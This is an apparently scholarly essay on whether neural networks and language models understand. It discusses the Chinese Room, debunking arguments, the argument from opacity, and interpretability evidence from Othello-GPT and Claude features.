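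Even without the fourth premise, the explanation of ELIZA is still good evidence that ELIZA understands nothing, because it shows that the program would reply in the same way whatever the words after "I am" meant. A good programmer could also have written the network that adds numbers on a clock, but the explanation of that network shows why its answers are right even for pairs that were not in its training data.

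### The Chinese Room

John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, is the classic example of a fully specified procedure that seems to lack understanding. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room and sends out sensible replies to Chinese messages by following a huge rule book that pairs messages with replies. Searle argues that the person does not understand Chinese, and that a computer following the same rules would not either.

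*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a common response to Searle's Chinese room argument, that the whole system of person and room understands Chinese even though the person doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and leave the room, and would still not understand Chinese. Supporters of the response can reply that the system would then be inside the person's head, and could still understand Chinese even if the person didn't. They and Searle disagree about whether a whole can understand something that its parts do not, which is much the same issue as in the fourth premise above.

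Searle argues that running a program is never sufficient for understanding, whatever the program's rules are. If he is right, this applies to readable and unreadable programs alike, so explaining a program would make no difference to whether running it is sufficient.

The thought experiment also does not show what interpreting the rules would reveal. The person can follow every rule without knowing what the rules achieve together, just as a network's makers can have all of its weights without knowing how it recognises a cat. Someone who interpreted the rule book might find a list of stored replies, or rules that keep track of who did what in a story. Searle would deny understanding in both cases, but many of his critics would treat the two differently.

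### When a mechanical explanation replaces a mental one

People often say that a language model is "just multiplying matrices" or "just predicting the next token". In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) analyse these as debunking arguments: we can explain a model's behaviour without mentioning understanding, so we have no reason to believe that it understands. Such an argument works only if the mechanical explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and is also the better explanation.

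The first condition is hard to meet because one event can have explanations at several levels. Someone opens an umbrella because they believe it is raining, and also because certain neurons made their muscles contract. Debunkers have to either accept that their argument applies to people too or explain why the two kinds of explanation compete only in machines.

Describing a model's training also does not settle whether the model understands. When a model predicts the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", we can also describe it as solving a logic problem. The model might have learned to reason because reasoning improves its predictions.

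Grzankowski and colleagues accept that some explanations do compete. A model trained on people's descriptions of their experiences could produce similar descriptions without having any experiences. So if the model reports being conscious, its training plausibly competes with consciousness as an explanation for the report.

As for the second condition, debunkers usually prefer the mechanical explanation for its simplicity, but simplicity decides only between explanations that are otherwise equally good, and matrix multiplication would explain any output, including nonsense. In a standard test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the model has to say where Sally will look for it. If the model answers correctly because it can work out what other people believe, it should also succeed with different stories, which we couldn't predict from knowing only that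 it multiplies matrices.

Debunkers could reply that if a model's calculations are enough to cause its output, there is nothing left for understanding to cause. This gives no special reason to doubt that machines understand, because the same reasoning applies to people, whose neurons may be enough to cause everything they do. Many philosophers would rather accept that an action has two sufficient causes than deny that beliefs cause actions.

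People who deny that a model understands make a stronger case when they give a more specific explanation of what it does. In one riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon due to operate on his injured son says, "I can't operate; that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, some language models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. One explanation is that they matched the riddle to an answer they had learned. This competes with the explanation that they worked out who the surgeon was, and it is better because it predicts the mistake.

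Grzankowski and colleagues compare such mistakes with one that people make. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" and don't notice that the ark was Noah's. They can still reason, so the mistake debunks that answer, not their general ability to reason. To debunk a model's general ability, a critic would have to show that learned answers also explain its successes, including those on problems unlike any in the training data. Interpretability research could supply that evidence by tracing how a model gets its right answers, but it could also find a mechanism that doesn't support the critic's case.

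Another kind of debunking argument is that a model has the wrong history for understanding. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model's text expresses no intention to communicate, because the model's training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may learn to represent people's intentions in order to predict what they write, and that it is hard to rule this out. If a model's history does exclude understanding, it does so whether or not anyone can interpret the model.

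### The argument from mystery

Other people reason in the opposite direction, that a model may well understand its subject because nobody can explain how it works. For this to be more than a remark about our ignorance, it needs a premise connecting the two:

1. The model behaves impressively.
2. Nobody can explain how it does so.
3. If it used a cheap mechanism, such as stored answers, somebody would probably have found it.
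4. The model therefore probably understands its subject.

Opacity alone is not enough to show understanding. Meteorologists know the equations that govern the air but often can't explain in detail why a storm formed over one valley and not the next, and nobody concludes from this that the weather understands anything. A network with random weights can also be very hard to interpret, even though it has learned nothing.

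A supporter could reply that neither example meets the first premise, since the weather has no questions to answer and a random network answers them badly. But then all the evidence may come from the good performance, so a fair test has to keep the performance the same and change only the opacity. If somebody obfuscated ELIZA's code until nobody could read it, the conversations would stay the same and the program would become mysterious, but it would understand no more than before. The third premise fails here because the program still uses the same simple mechanism, even though nobody can find it.

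| | People can explain it | People cannot fully explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Understands nothing | ELIZA | The weather, a random network, obfuscated ELIZA |
| Has some understanding, on at least one account | The network that adds on a clock | The human brain |

The third premise could still be true of a particular network if researchers had searched it with methods that usually find stored answers and shortcuts in similar networks known to use them. Finding none would be much stronger evidence than a general failure to understand the network.

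### How far the comparison with brains goes

Nobody can explain in detail how a human brain understands a sentence, but hardly anyone doubts that people understand sentences. A system can therefore understand something even if nobody can interpret its mechanism. An argument that a network cannot understand anything simply because it is uninterpretable would apply equally to people.

The comparison also counts against the argument based on ELIZA. If neuroscientists explained how the brain works out what a sentence means, most of us would think they had discovered how people understand sentences, not that people don't understand them. A skeptic could still deny that people understand anything, but then a lack of understanding would not distinguish machines from people.

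The brain doesn't support the argument from mystery either. Long before anyone studied neurons, people credited one another with understanding because of what others said and did, not because brains were hard to explain.

We have more reason to attribute minds to other people than to language models. Each of us can start from our own case, and other people resemble us in their bodies and behaviour, so the best explanation of what they do is that they have minds too. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that we have less evidence with a chatbot, but think that conversation can still justify a provisional belief that it has a mind. They cite Stevan Harnad's example of a lifelong pen-pal. We would be sure that the pen-pal had a mind, and Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to change our view only because the pen-pal turned out to be a machine.

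If we discovered that the pen-pal was a language model, however, we would learn not only that it was a machine but also that it had trained on an enormous amount of human text and might have stored a good deal of it. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, behaviour that justifies attributing understanding to a person may not justify attributing it to a language model, which has far more room for memorised answers and shortcuts. The same letters would be weaker evidence of understanding if they came from a model than from a person, though they could still be evidence.

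Beckmann and Queloz also note that networks are easier to examine than brains. As the tools improve, failing to find signs of understanding in a network could therefore become more informative than failing to find them in a brain. The comparison with brains shows that opacity does not rule out understanding, but it gives no reason to think that a particular network understands anything.

### Three kinds of understanding in language models

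Some philosophers look for understanding in particular mechanisms instead of treating mechanism as evidence against understanding. Beckmann and Queloz think that understanding consists in seeing connections, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding that a language model could have.

| Kind of understanding | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One feature responds to many descriptions of the same thing and affects the output | The model responds separately to each wording, or never uses the feature |
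| State of the world | Connections between features match facts, or an internal state follows changes in a situation | The model repeats memorised phrases without connecting the things they mention |
| Principled | A compact circuit gives the right answers for a whole class of cases | The model relies on stored answers or on shortcuts that fail in new cases |

Their main example of conceptual understanding is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It activates on pictures of the bridge and on descriptions of it in several languages, and it activates most strongly only when the bridge is present. When researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

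A circuit can be easy to explain and still not amount to principled understanding. The induction head, for example, is a circuit that continues repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" appears in a text and "Michael" appears again later, the circuit finds what followed the first "Michael" and makes "Jordan" more likely. The same steps work for any name and even for random tokens. Beckmann and Queloz consider this a general procedure but not principled understanding, because it copies a sequence without connecting any facts.

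Their criteria do not include difficulty of interpretation, and they expect some of a model's features to match no human concept. But they treat ease of interpretation as evidence in the case of Othello-GPT, a model trained to predict legal moves. Researchers first tried to read the positions of the black and white pieces from its activations with linear probes, which look for a separate direction for each property. These probes made many errors, while more flexible probes got as few as 1.7 per cent of squares wrong.

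A sceptic could still compare the model to a climate simulation. The simulation has no variable for jet streams, but a suitable program could detect them in its numbers, and we wouldn't say the simulation understands jet streams. Other researchers then looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and this time they could read the board almost perfectly with linear probes. Beckmann and Queloz think this answers the sceptic, because the model has arranged the information in an orderly way that people can read.

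If the success of the linear probes is evidence of understanding, their earlier failure must have been evidence against it. That evidence turned out to be weak, because the earlier probes tested for each piece's colour, while the model kept track of whose piece it was. Beckmann and Queloz have better evidence from interventions. When researchers changed the model's record of a square, the model predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board.

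The interventions show that Othello-GPT uses its record of the board, but this does not fully answer the sceptic. Changing the winds that make up a simulated jet stream would also change the weather that the simulation produces later. Someone who thinks that understanding requires more than using a representation can accept what the interventions show.

Beckmann and Queloz also describe language models as a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms working in parallel. For example, researchers found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it, so the model is less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd. The model may have some principled understanding of logic and still give the wrong answer.

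Researchers can sometimes separate a model's memorisation from its more general abilities before they can explain the circuits behind either. For example, they have measured how much a model's average loss rises when its weights change slightly. Weights that the model uses for many inputs have a large effect on the average, while weights that it needs for only a few have a small one. Removing parts of the weights that had a small effect made the model much worse at reciting memorised text and recalling facts, but largely preserved its logical reasoning.

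### Fractured understanding

Freeborn proposes a more general account, meant to apply to people, organisations and many kinds of network. On this account, a system understands a property of something if it meets four conditions:

- It contains an internal model that is good enough for predicting the property.
- The internal model follows the property without memorising examples.
- Stable rules connect the internal model to the thing itself, such as a rule that assigns each token to a square on a board.
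- The system can use the internal model to work out the property.

Evidence for such understanding includes predictions that stay right when irrelevant details change, and an internal model that does not grow in proportion to the number of training examples. Success that depends on accidental details of those examples is evidence of memorisation. Information that only an outside researcher can extract does not meet the fourth condition.

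That condition is a problem for one of Freeborn's own examples. A small network learned to assign a number to every point in a region of space, so that the points with the value zero would form the surface of a ring. The trained network's zero points formed a surface with exactly one hole, although nobody had given the network information about holes. Freeborn concludes that the system understands this property. But a separate procedure extracts the surface and works out the number of holes. Freeborn treats the extraction step as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. If the whole procedure is only the investigator's tool, the network has learned the right shape but cannot work out how many holes the shape has.

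Freeborn's "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" is that deep learning systems often have real understanding, but that it typically consists of many locally reliable pieces rather than a few general principles. Training finds such patchworks easily, and there is little pressure to replace them once they predict well enough. We would expect a network with fractured understanding to fail suddenly after small changes that should not matter, or to rely on regularities that exist only in its training data. If a network uses a single procedure that covers every case, like the one for modular addition, that counts against fracture in that network, but it does not refute the hypothesis, which allows for exceptions. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to find out how common exceptions are, and Freeborn's four worked examples are too few to show this.

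Freeborn's four conditions for understanding do not include being easy to interpret either. Freeborn describes Othello-GPT's internal model as illegible to humans, and says that the network does not need the researchers' probes to understand the game. Legibility matters for Freeborn's ideal of scientific understanding, which uses explicit symbols that other people can inspect and criticise. A network can fall short of this ideal and still understand its subject, just as someone who can't write down the equations for a ball's path can still understand it well enough to catch the ball.

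One sign of fracture on Freeborn's list is that a network's internal variables match neither the natural variables of its subject nor variables that people can easily read. These are separate problems. The networks that multiply modulo a prime looked disorderly until researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, but their variables had suited multiplication all along. If being hard to read counted as fracture, reordering the numbers would have improved the networks' understanding without changing the networks.
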